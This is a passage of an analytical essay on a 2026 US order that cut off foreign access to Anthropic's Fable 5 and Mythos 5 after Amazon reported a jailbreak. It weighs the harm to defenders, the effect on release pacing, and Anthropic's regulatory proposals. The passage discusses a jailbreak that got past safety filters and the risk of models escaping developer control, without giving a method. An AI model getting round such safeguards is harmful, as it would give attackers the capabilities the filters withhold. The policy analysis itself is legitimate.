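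The same bypass is therefore more serious in a stronger model, but only if it gives an attacker the model's stronger abilities. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, thought this bypass did not. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), he said that Fable 5 could produce a "proof of concept", a demonstration that an attacker could exploit a flaw, but that only the Mythos models could turn it into a fully autonomous attack. Nobody could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask for every security bug, he said, and Amazon did not claim otherwise. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* likewise concluded that the abilities described in Amazon's report were "by all accounts" not cutting-edge.

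Dalton's demand for consistent treatment is justified on the published evidence. It would not be justified if the NSA had found that the jailbreak unlocked the Mythos-level abilities, but the agency's reported conclusion is too brief to show whether the NSA found this.

A jailbreak of Fable 5 also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had the model without its cybersecurity safeguards. Worries about foreign access explain this better. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, listed unauthorized Chinese access among the government's reported concerns. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) also reported a fear that adversaries would steal the models' weights and growing concern about insiders at AI companies. The jailbreak seems to explain the timing of the order, while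 these worries explain why it applied to both models and to Anthropic's foreign staff. But because the worries existed before June 12, they give less support to a 90-minute deadline.

### What defenders lost

Stamos organized an open letter asking the administration to reverse the restrictions. It had more than 40 signatures by the evening of June 14 and nearly 150 by June 16, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories included security chiefs, researchers and executives from companies such as Adobe, Zoom and Sophos. They wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it, and that GPT-5.5, older Claude models and Chinese models could do what had alarmed the White House. Defenders use proofs of concept too, to understand a flaw and confirm that a patch works.

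The signatories would have to deal with the attacks the government feared, so their view carries weight. But Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had signed without reading Amazon's paper, although Stamos had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* also relays a report that some signatories had warned about the dangers of Mythos in April. A person can consistently fear the restricted model and think the public version is safe enough.

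The claim that defenders lost tools is harder to accept in full. If other models had the abilities that worried officials, defenders could use those models too. The signatories could reply that Fable 5 was better at the coding work its filters allowed, and that the jailbreak unlocked only ordinary abilities. But those filters blocked so much security work that, by the letter's own account, they became a joke among security professionals on launch day. Losing Mythos 5 probably mattered more to the vetted organizations that had it, but approved American ones got it back after two weeks. Moussouris had warned that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders, and she was at least partly right, because the classifier that Anthropic added interrupts more harmless debugging.

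R Street extended the argument about defenders on June 25 in *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* (2026). Ed Tarnowski argued that attackers would keep improving their tools whatever Washington did, so banks, hospitals and utilities needed the best models as early as possible. He reasoned that the bugs already exist and that a model that finds them helps whoever gets to use it first. He also criticized staged releases in general, including Anthropic's, which went well beyond the June 14 complaint about one unexplained order.

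Tarnowski points to evidence that weaker models are already close to Mythos Preview. On CyberGym, a test in which models reproduce real software vulnerabilities, Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 scored 66.6 percent and Mythos Preview scored 83.1 percent. He calls the difference significant but stresses how capable the older model is. However, Mythos Preview failed about half as often as Opus 4.6.

Tarnowski also cites a report by Aisle, a company that sells vulnerability repair, that eight small, cheap models all detected a flaw Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos. But Aisle gave the models the relevant code, and recognizing a flaw there is much easier than finding it in an entire operating system. His argument supports giving defenders early access more than it supports releasing such models to everyone at once. A hospital may take months to install a patch, and an attacker with the same model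 could exploit the flaw in the meantime.

Technology companies have since made a similar point about urgency in OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. The signatories expect AI-enabled attacks to become far more widespread within months and see "a limited window" for strengthening defenses. On that view, a mistaken shutdown itself harms security, and officials should weigh that harm even in an emergency.

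### Speed, secrecy and the missing evidence

The case for acting first and explaining later was strongest on the Friday afternoon, when officials had an alarming report, an agency that seemed to confirm it and a company that would not pause. The case weakened each day after that. Within a week, the government could have tested the jailbreak on GPT-5.5 and other models and told Anthropic in writing what it had found. Ball thought officials had made a technical judgment without enough time or context, and with political prejudices about the company. A temporary order would have accounted for this by lapsing after a few days unless officials produced a finding, but the June 12 order had no end date.

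Security researchers commonly keep the details of a flaw private until the maker has fixed it, so officials had good reason not to publish the technique. But this did not justify giving Anthropic only verbal evidence, because the company had to fix the flaw. The government could also have publicly described how severe the flaw was in general terms without helping attackers, particularly once the new classifier was in place.

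When the controls ended, several facts that would settle the dispute were still not public:

- Amazon's paper, which people outside the dispute know mainly through Anthropic and Moussouris.
- The NSA's analysis, including whether the agency reproduced Amazon's result or found a broader way past the safeguards.
- What the other five companies found. Anthropic understood on June 12 that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.
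- What officials told Anthropic on the calls, and whether they offered to let the company keep the models online while it investigated.
- Whether anyone used the jailbreak to cause harm. Anthropic said on June 12 that nobody had disclosed such a case to it.

Whether the immediate takedown was justified depends mostly on the NSA's analysis. If it showed that an ordinary customer could access most of Mythos 5's abilities, taking Fable 5 offline that evening was reasonable, even if the order was badly drafted. If it only confirmed what Amazon had demonstrated, the government shut down a product over work that competing models would do on request.

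## Whether unpredictable orders delay new AI models

In *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, Chilson and Thierer predict that companies will "slow-walk new models" if the government keeps issuing orders like the June 12 one. They don't explain why such orders would lead to delays, and the connection is less obvious than it sounds.

### How the fear of a recall could slow a launch

A company with a finished model has to weigh what it would earn by launching now against what it would lose if the government forced it to withdraw the model. Besides a few weeks of sales, it may permanently lose customers and the confidence of investors. Bove (2026) noted in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that the risk of another shutdown could hinder the sale.

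If officials had said which failures would trigger an order, the company could make a recall less likely by testing for them and fixing them. But no such standard existed in June, and one source told Axios that a common scale for jailbreaks might have averted the export controls. A company also may not be able to rule out jailbreaks altogether, since Anthropic suspected that perfect resistance to them was not yet possible.

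So the company might wait and use the time for more tests or meetings with officials. It might sell the model only to customers the government trusts, or keep it in-house.

Unpredictable orders give a company reason to delay a model only if waiting lowers the risk of an order or teaches the company something, such as how officials react when a rival launches first. If an order were just as likely in a month as it is today, whatever the company did in the meantime, the company would lose a month's sales by waiting and gain nothing. Chilson and Thierer don't address whether waiting would lower the risk or teach the company anything.

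### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a new model would earn its maker $50 million a week in profit, and a recall would cost $1 billion in all. The company guesses that launching today carries a 30 percent chance of a recall. Its expected loss from a recall is 30 percent of $1 billion, or $300 million. The table compares this with four alternatives, using invented figures throughout.

| Choice | Profit given up | Chance of a recall | Expected loss from a recall | Total expected cost |
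| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Launch today | $0 | 30% | $300 million | $300 million |
| Wait four weeks and test, without knowing what triggers a recall | $200 million | 25% | $250 million | $450 million |
| Wait four weeks and settle officials' concerns | $200 million | 5% | $50 million | $250 million |
| Sell only to vetted customers for four weeks during the talks | $100 million | 10% | $100 million | $200 million |
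| Test for one week against a published standard | $50 million | 2% | $20 million | $70 million |

Testing blindly is worse than launching today, because the company gives up $200 million to reduce its expected loss by only $50 million. Four weeks of talks are slightly better than launching today. A limited launch costs even less because half the sales continue, so on these figures a frightened company would release its model to fewer people rather than delay it.

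The result depends heavily on the company's guess about the initial chance of a recall. Waiting for talks costs $250 million in total, so it beats an immediate launch only if the company puts that chance above 25 percent. Two companies with equally risky models could guess differently, so that one waits while the other launches. A published standard would let them replace the guess with a test result.

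If a rival is about to launch a similar model, each week of waiting might cost $100 million instead of $50 million. Four weeks of talks would then cost $450 million in total, and the company would do better to launch today and accept the risk of an order.

A published standard doesn't always shorten the wait. A model that fails the test might need eight weeks of repairs, costing its maker $400 million in lost profit. The maker would have to accept that delay, because launching a model known to fail would almost certainly lead to a recall. The testers also need enough staff, or companies will wait in a queue to be tested instead of waiting for officials to decide. Axios reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had a budget of $15 million, while the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that the center needed $84 million a year to carry out Trump's AI plan.

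### The release record since July

Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing models at short intervals after the takedown. Their main releases from July to November included these:

| Date in 2026 | Company | Release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 9 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6, for the public |
| July 24 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 |
| September 1 | Anthropic | Fable 5.1 for the public, Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners |
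| September 3 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, in stages |
| September 22 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| September 22 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol and Luna, two cheaper models |
| November 9 | Anthropic | Fable 5.2 for the public, Mythos 5.2 for vetted organizations |

OpenAI released its two models on September 22 within minutes of Anthropic's launch, and both companies cut prices. Riley (2026) concluded in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI counters* that the two companies "aren't yet slowing down". Such competition puts a company that delays a release at a disadvantage.

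Five weeks earlier, on August 19, Siegler (2026) had described a different situation in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, writing that the leading labs seemed to have "sort of paused". He noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had both held models back or were still doing so. He thought Google, the other large American developer, had fallen behind again, probably because of some mix of internal politics, lack of focus and interest in other parts of AI.

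Chilson and Thierer predicted that models would arrive later than they otherwise would have. The busy autumn of releases does not refute this, because nobody can observe when Anthropic and OpenAI would have launched their models without the June 12 order. Even if the order delayed each model by two weeks, the table would look much the same. Comparing the autumn with the months before June would not help much either, because a general speed-up in AI development could hide a delay.

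Fable 5.1 came out 84 days after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 came out 69 days after that. The first interval includes the shutdown and is 15 days longer than the second, which is close to the 18 days the controls lasted. Two intervals are far too few to establish that the order set Anthropic's schedule back by about two weeks, and the amount of work in each upgrade could easily explain the difference. Dated launch plans from inside the labs would be much better evidence, as would testimony about a finished model that a company held back for fear of an order.

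### The delays with known causes

GPT-5.6 is the clearest case of a delay attributed to the government. The public got the model 13 days after a small group of approved partners did. OpenAI complained at the time that such a process "keeps the best tools from users", but after it announced the wide release, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that it had been "a very productive process". OpenAI needed officials' goodwill both times, so neither remark reliably shows how much the delay hurt the company. The White House maintained that the timing of releases rested "entirely with the companies", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

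This episode only partly supports Chilson and Thierer. It shows that government pressure can delay a model, but officials asked for this delay directly, whereas Chilson and Thierer predicted that companies would slow down on their own for fear of an order that might never come. Altman came closest to admitting this when he also told CNBC, "You really want to be confident in your safety claims", and said that otherwise the world would become uncomfortable very fast. A company that spends more time on its safety claims for that reason may well release its models later, but Altman did not say that OpenAI had done so.

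OpenAI gave a different reason for its other delay that summer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reported that in early August the company paused some internal work on Astra and postponed its wider release because the model had turned out to be much better at cybersecurity tasks. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's safety framework. It also cited a recent security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

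Astra turned out to be OpenAI's first model at that level, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026), but OpenAI still began releasing it less than four weeks after news of the pause. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) dates the start to September 3, and paid users and developers were due to get the model over the following week.

Fear of the government may have contributed to the pause. OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic when officials thought a model's safeguards had failed, and by August the White House was planning to vet frontier models. But Siegler lists several other possible motives for a slower pace, including a shortage of computing power and a wish to control spending before going public. The labs may also have been alarmed by what their models could do. OpenAI's account fits that explanation, and its concern about Astra's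 hacking ability would have been a good reason to pause even without the June 12 order.

Anthropic's release pace is even harder to interpret, because the company has argued for slowing down. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), it described the model as its first release since it had called for "pacing the frontier", and said that outside evaluators had tested it before launch. If Anthropic's releases do slow down, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the company is afraid of officials or following its own advice.

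### Narrower releases

A company can also respond to the threat of a recall by launching on time but letting fewer people use the full model. Release dates would not reveal this. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.2 on November 9, for example, but that date doesn't show whether a particular bank can use it.

Some models besides the Mythos ones were also released with limits. Riley reports that even Opus 5.5, a cheaper and less specialized product, routes most cybersecurity tasks to the older Opus 4.8, much as Fable 5 did.

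Most of this narrowing, however, began before the June 12 order, with Mythos Preview and the original filters on Fable 5. The best example of a restriction the order did cause is the classifier Anthropic added to get the controls lifted. Anthropic has since expanded the programs through which organizations doing security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos, the full model, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

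### When a delay is worth having

Delaying a model that would help criminals break into hospitals can't be a loss to the public, although Chilson and Thierer count every delay as one. In the invented example, suppose that four more weeks of work on safeguards would cost the company $200 million in profit but spare other people $250 million in expected damage. Society as a whole would gain from the delay, but the company may well launch anyway because it bears the cost while other people get the benefit. The threat of a recall gives it a reason to wait.

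This is the best reply to the slow-walking argument, and OpenAI's pause over Astra suggests that even a leading lab sometimes considers a delay worthwhile. But the threat of an order has to depend on how dangerous a model is. If companies don't know what triggers an order, a cautious one may hold back a harmless model while a bold one releases a dangerous model. Companies may also spend the weeks of delay meeting with officials instead of fixing problems. OpenAI, by contrast, paused over a specific ability that its written framework had already identified. A company can relax a framework it wrote itself, which is a reason to want a public standard, but that doesn't make unexplained orders any more likely to target the dangerous models.

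### Whether the threat persists

Fear of another order could affect launches long after the controls on Fable 5 ended, if companies still think one is possible. In October, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, gave them reason to think so. According to *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026), an interviewer asked him whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, and he said they were. He cited earlier limits on encryption exports and on foreign nationals' use of a technology, and added that the government had other tools, such as enforcement by the Justice Department.

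The labs have to take Michael seriously even though he doesn't run the Commerce Department, which issues export controls. He is a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, where he handles the government's relationship with the labs. A White House official had also named export controls as a possible penalty. Michael spoke more than three months after the Commerce Department withdrew the June 12 controls, and he described the controls as proof that the government would act. He said Anthropic had refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours.

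Michael's remarks make the threat more credible and, in one respect, more predictable. He connected the controls to Anthropic's refusal, so other labs can infer that they can lower their risk by doing what officials ask. In the example, a company that expects to comply would put the chance of a forced recall well below 30 percent and would have less reason to delay a launch. It would still not know what officials might ask for. Michael promised that the administration would "act with urgency should there ever be a real issue", but did not say what counts as one.

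### What customers had to plan for

Losing Fable 5 itself probably hurt most customers only modestly. The model had been on sale for three days, too short a time for many companies to rebuild their software around it, and Anthropic's older models stayed online. Customers that had already moved important work to Fable 5 were worse off. Legion LegalTech, which sued, said it was one of them. The same shutdown a year after launch would have been far more disruptive.

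In a report published on the Monday after the order, the technology research firm Gartner said that a government had for the first time blocked access to an AI model that customers were already using, and that this probably wouldn't be the last time. It told companies to treat "unpredictable government interventions" as an operational risk, alongside a supplier's own failures, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*.

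Gartner's warning is a forecast and doesn't measure what the 18 days cost anyone. But a company that takes it seriously has to spend money even if no order comes. It needs a second supplier, and it has to check that its software still works after switching, because two models rarely answer the same request the same way. Choosing another American lab would protect it from an order against one company, but not from a rule covering every American frontier model.

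### Foreign customers and other suppliers

Customers abroad have more reason to worry, since the June 12 order was aimed at foreigners. Two days later, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said that losing Mythos and Fable was the sort of thing that can happen with "overreliance on certain models", and that it was never a good idea to have only one option. Axios also mentioned a European Union plan to depend less on foreign technology, but the EU had launched that plan at the start of June, so the order did not prompt it, though it may have strengthened the case for it.

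Other suppliers saw an opportunity. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, report that the Chinese lab Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model the day after the order, under a license that lets any company download it and run it on its own machines. The city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Chinese technology a day later. The Japanese AI lab Sakana advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defense contractor, advised customers to use models they could run themselves.

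Graylin and Rosenwasser say none of this was a coincidence. That may be true of the advertising, but Z.ai must have built GLM-5.2 before it knew about the order, because nobody trains a competitive model overnight. They also cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Chinese models that anyone can download rose from under 2 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among its top models in 2026. That rise began in 2024, so an order issued in June 2026 can't have caused it. OpenRouter's customers also chose a service that makes switching easy, so they are probably quicker to change suppliers than a typical bank or ministry. Better evidence would be contracts that foreign customers canceled or declined to renew because of the takedown.

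Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Axios he thought Chinese models would make an attractive backup for some uses, particularly when customers can download them. But he said no other country comes close enough to the United States in data centers or chips to make the Trump administration reconsider. A White House spokesman also pointed to America's lead and said the administration was balancing innovation with security concerns that its allies share.

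If foreign customers start to leave, American labs will have another reason to launch quickly, because every week of delay gives foreign rivals more time to win those customers. Chilson and Thierer warned that the order would both slow new models and weaken American leadership in AI. Both could happen, but the labs would lose more by deliberately delaying models as foreign competition grows.

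## Whether Anthropic's support for regulation invited the order

Two days before Lutnick sent his letter, Anthropic's chief executive published an essay calling for a law that would let the government block dangerous AI models. Many people who heard about the takedown that weekend concluded that Anthropic had got what it wanted. In *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, Chilson and Thierer said the gloating on social media was unsurprising and quoted a common refrain, "play stupid games, win stupid prizes", but they didn't think the order should be celebrated.

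### What Amodei proposed on June 10

Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic had until then asked mainly for transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests, and had helped pass such laws in California, New York and Illinois. He had thought that stricter rules written in 2023 or 2024 would probably miss the real dangers. He cites Mythos Preview as his main evidence that those dangers have now arrived.

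He compares frontier models to airplanes and wants rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. If a model falls short of high safety standards, he writes, its release "should be blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety". The proposal has three main parts:

1. A qualified third party tests every model above a set amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers.
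2. The tester is either a government agency or a private organization that the government authorizes and inspects.
3. If the assessment shows an unacceptable risk in one of the four areas, the government may block or deter the model's deployment.

Amodei adds that there must be "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", but he doesn't describe any.

Anthropic published a more detailed framework the same day. According to Quartz (2026), it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations by developers that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development.

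The essay doesn't settle whether a model that passes its tests also needs official approval. The comparison with the FAA suggests that it does, because an airline can't fly passengers in a new type of airliner until the agency has certified it. But the proposal itself gives the government only the power to stop a model, so a model could go on sale without approval unless officials blocked it.

### The argument that Anthropic asked for this

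The writer SE Gyges made the case most directly, arguing in *Did Anthropic Ask For This?* (2026) that Anthropic got what it had asked for, "letter for letter and word for word". Gyges goes through Amodei's paragraph on the blocking power clause by clause and finds that the order satisfies each one. The government blocked a model that a third party, Amazon, had assessed, and the danger was a cybersecurity risk, one of the four Amodei named. Gyges says that courts already provide the protection against favoritism and arbitrary decisions that the paragraph calls for.

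Amazon hardly counts as a qualified evaluator. It invested in Anthropic and sold its models, and nobody had authorized it to judge whether they were safe to release. Gyges could have made a stronger case by citing the National Security Agency, which reviewed Amazon's finding, because Amodei would allow a government agency to do the testing. But the agency had no published standard to test Fable 5 against.

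The argument about courts is even weaker. Export control is among the areas where courts protect companies least, because Congress exempted it from the usual review for arbitrary decisions. Gyges also writes that the order was "probably at least somewhat" politically motivated or arbitrary. If so, it lacked the protection that Amodei had set as a condition for granting the power.

Gyges does not discuss the essay's last part, on foreign policy, where the order and the proposal differ most. Amodei asks there for tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment bound for adversaries. He also wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips and the benefits of AI among its members. The June 12 order, by contrast, cut off Britons and Canadians along with everyone else.

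Gyges is more persuasive about Anthropic's judgment. The company kept asking for more government power over AI after the presidency changed hands, even though, in Gyges's view, the Pentagon had tried to destroy it earlier in the year. Amodei requested a power that the same administration would have been the first to use, and he gave the safeguards against abuse half a sentence. He had also written that officials should be able to reverse a release, but two days later he declined to reverse one when they asked. He could answer that he wanted an assessment first, but officials understandably found his refusal strange.

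Gyges adds that Anthropic mostly imagined such rules applying to others, especially open source projects, academics and smaller companies. The thresholds in the June framework count against this claim, since they would cover Anthropic and exempt nearly all academics and small firms.

*How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war*, in the conservative Washington Examiner, notes that the company had repeatedly urged governments to create "authority with teeth" over unsafe models, and that some people saw the order as poetic justice. But the article calls the order "rushed, opaque, and legally dubious".

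None of this shows that Amodei's essay caused the order. Lutnick used existing powers, and the National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic's years of warnings may still have made officials quicker to believe that a jailbreak of its model was an emergency.

### Anthropic's reply

In its statement on the evening of June 12, Anthropic said it still believed the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts. It complained that the order did not follow "principles of transparency, fairness and facts", according to UC Today's *Why the US Restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable*.

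This answers the charge of hypocrisy. Supporting regulation does not mean agreeing to be penalized without being told the details of the alleged violation. Amodei had also written in the essay, before he had any grievance about Fable 5, that governments should usually be slow to use their most serious powers.

The reply is weaker against the worry that officials would abuse the new power too. Amodei left "unacceptable risks" undefined, and the officials who acted on June 12 would surely have said that a jailbroken Fable 5 posed one. If an evaluator friendly to them had written a supporting report, much the same takedown could have been lawful under his proposal. Anthropic could at least have read the report and disputed it. Whether it could have done so before losing the model depends on protective measures that Amodei had not yet designed.

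### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture well before the takedown. In the remark that Chilson and Thierer quote, he also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he thought was harming startups. He thinks Anthropic uses fear of AI to get strict rules that it can afford to follow and its rivals can't.

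A milder suspicion is that Anthropic's warnings of danger are advertising. Ben Thompson wrote in Stratechery that he sympathized with people who hold this view, since Anthropic had called Mythos Preview too dangerous to release and then sold a version with safeguards two months later. On the day the essay appeared, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that it would revive both suspicions. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* called the essay's timing deliberate and noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

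The dispute resumed in mid-August on a podcast Sacks co-hosts, according to Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*. The investor Gavin Baker said he had heard that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks called the supposed remark hubristic and repeated his charge of regulatory capture.

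Amodei replied in a long post on X. He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading AI companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, and pointed to exemptions for firms with low revenue or low spending on training. He thought AI tends to concentrate economic power because powerful models need so much computing power, but he considered this very different from expecting only one or a few companies to survive.

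Sacks answered that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor vehicle offices that Americans associate with long waits. He wrote that it would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and hold America back against China, which would not accept the same limits. In his view, Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize".

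That last line is hard to reconcile with Sacks's defense of the June 12 order, under which one cabinet secretary decided who could use two models. He could reply that the order dealt with a single flaw and ended within three weeks, whereas a regulator would be permanent. But a lab waiting for Lutnick's permission was also in a queue, and it didn't know how long the wait would be.

The exemptions in the June framework are good evidence for Amodei. A startup that trained a very large model but earned $100 million from AI and spent $400 million on research would be exempt from the rules. The exemptions give less help to a challenger that is catching up, because once its research spending passed $1 billion, it would need the same tests as Anthropic, perhaps with far less revenue to pay for them. A power to reverse releases would also be harder on large developers that publish their models' weights,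 because they can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. Amodei says he wants to leave room for such models, but he doesn't explain how in the essay.

Kahn took Amodei's side, pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. He accepted that big chains find it easier to comply, but thought the public was still better off with rules. His example shows that regulation and competition can coexist. It is less relevant to queues, because Sacks was worried about a test for each new model, and restaurants don't need an inspection for each new dish.

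### Whether the takedown was a partial win

Chilson and Thierer thought the precedent might help Anthropic, which they expected to "meekly suggest" licensing before release once the export controls ended. The Washington Examiner article makes a similar prediction, on the grounds that the order had left the whole industry wanting a more predictable process and Anthropic already had one to offer.

The order is a weak legal precedent, but it mattered more politically. Lutnick required a license for foreign access to two models already in use, which is much narrower than requiring approval before any American can use a new one, and no court upheld even that. Within two weeks the White House had asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, extending the idea that officials may decide who gets a new model to a second company.

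The legislation Anthropic sought afterward is a better test of the prediction. On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check the labs' models. A lab could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to the department.

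To block a model, the department would have to convince a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public.

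| | Amodei's June proposal | The October draft | Licensing before release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who tests the model | A government agency, or evaluators it authorizes and inspects | Evaluators who certify themselves | The licensing agency, or testers it accepts |
| Who can stop it | The government | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | The licensing agency |
| Who has to prove what | Officials rely on a third party's finding of unacceptable risk | Officials prove an imminent catastrophe | The company proves that the model is safe |
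| If officials do nothing | The model can probably go on sale | The model can go on sale | The model stays off the market |

The draft has little in common with a licensing system beyond mandatory outside testing. Chilson and Thierer were right that Anthropic would come back with its own framework, but wrong to expect an "FDA for AI". The draft is closer to what they had asked Congress for in June, with a written standard, a set procedure and a civilian agency in charge. It would also override some state AI laws, which Thierer had long wanted, though he and Chilson might well object to the mandatory evaluations.

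If the draft had been law on June 12, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a judge that Fable 5 was about to make a catastrophic cyberattack possible. If Anthropic's account of the jailbreak is accurate, the department would almost certainly have failed. It might have succeeded if the National Security Agency had found a much broader way past the safeguards, but officials would have had to present that evidence in court.

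### How the draft was received

Anthropic's leaked draft bill infuriated safety advocates. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company, long seen as the safety-minded lab, as "on the defensive". Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, one of the four House members who had questioned Lutnick about the June 12 order. Hashim found Anthropic's version much weaker because it set no standards for evaluators and made it very hard to block a dangerous model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He objected that the court would have to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it on sale.

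Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering labs the cheapest and least bothersome audits. If he is right, the October draft is better evidence of regulatory capture than anything Sacks cited, though of a different kind. Sacks accused Anthropic of wanting rules too strict for its rivals to follow, while Bullock describes audits too lenient to trouble any of the big labs, including Anthropic. A single government tester may create the queues that Sacks fears, but private testers who depend on the labs for business may go easy on them. In June Amodei had proposed that the government inspect private evaluators, which would have reduced the second risk, but the October draft left this out.

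The draft would also have overridden the California, New York and Illinois laws that Anthropic had helped pass. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. His fuller reply appears in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft translated the June framework into a bill because policymakers wanted to see it in that form, and that it did not contain everything Anthropic would like. The casualty and damage thresholds came from California law. He defended the role of the courts by saying that the power to halt a model is substantial and "should be guarded against abuse".

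The takedown may explain some of this caution. Hashim describes the draft as self-protection by a company that a "capricious executive branch" had targeted. The timing fits, since Amodei would have let the government do the blocking in June, but by October the draft required a judge to do it. But a company about to sell shares also has commercial reasons to prefer weak rules, and the draft alone isn't enough to tell which motive mattered more. The draft also may not reflect Amodei's own views. In early December he said that he had not read it, that his team had gone beyond its task, and that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

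Mowshowitz, a blogger who wants stronger rules on AI, drew the opposite lesson from June. He thinks the government must be able to take down a dangerous model first and argue about it later, because some mistakes with AI can't be undone. He writes that the government already did this with Fable 5, but in "a terrible ad hoc fashion" that damaged relations with allies. He would prefer that the government have a formal power to act at once, and that companies be able to challenge its use quickly in court. Cimino had compared the draft with the law on urgent workplace dangers, and Mowshowitz points out that under that law a judge can issue a temporary order without notifying the company first.

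Cimino also said that the draft would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers, but Stanciuc reports that the draft would bar any other agency or official from suspending a model. Both may be right, because a license requirement for foreign users is not formally a suspension, even if it has the same effect. If Cimino is right, the Commerce Department could lose in court under Anthropic's bill and still send the company another letter like its June 12 letter.

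## Congressional rules, government licensing and executive discretion

Chilson and Thierer want Congress to write rules for frontier models so that no lab faces another order like the one on June 12. Many of their opponents on AI regulation also want a statute. It is harder to agree on how much discretion it should give officials, and on whether a developer must prove a model safe or the government must prove it dangerous.

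### The case for rules

A written rule lets a lab test for problems before launch and makes favoritism easier to spot. If a statute had defined the prohibited failure in June, anyone could have asked whether GPT-5.5 had the same failure as Fable 5.

Judges also need a published rule to apply. Even without the exemption that shields export controls from the usual court review, a judge would have had no published standard on jailbreaks for judging the June 12 order. Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, describes companies as still nominally free to release their models if they meet standards "devised in secret". The Civitas Institute, a research center at the University of Texas, argues that the president currently has no legal basis for a system of vetting models before release. It cites Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 opinion in the Supreme Court case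 that stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Jackson warned that "comprehensive and undefined presidential powers" carry grave dangers as well as practical advantages.

A statute is also harder to undo. The Trump administration dropped the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule without a vote in Congress, while repealing a statute takes a vote in both chambers. But if a law leaves the main judgment to the commerce secretary, the next secretary can decide differently while the law stays the same.

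The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argues that Congress should legislate as soon as possible, whether or not the June 12 order was right. It says officials were caught by surprise, used powers that were not designed for frontier AI, and gave the company no due process.

### The case for discretion

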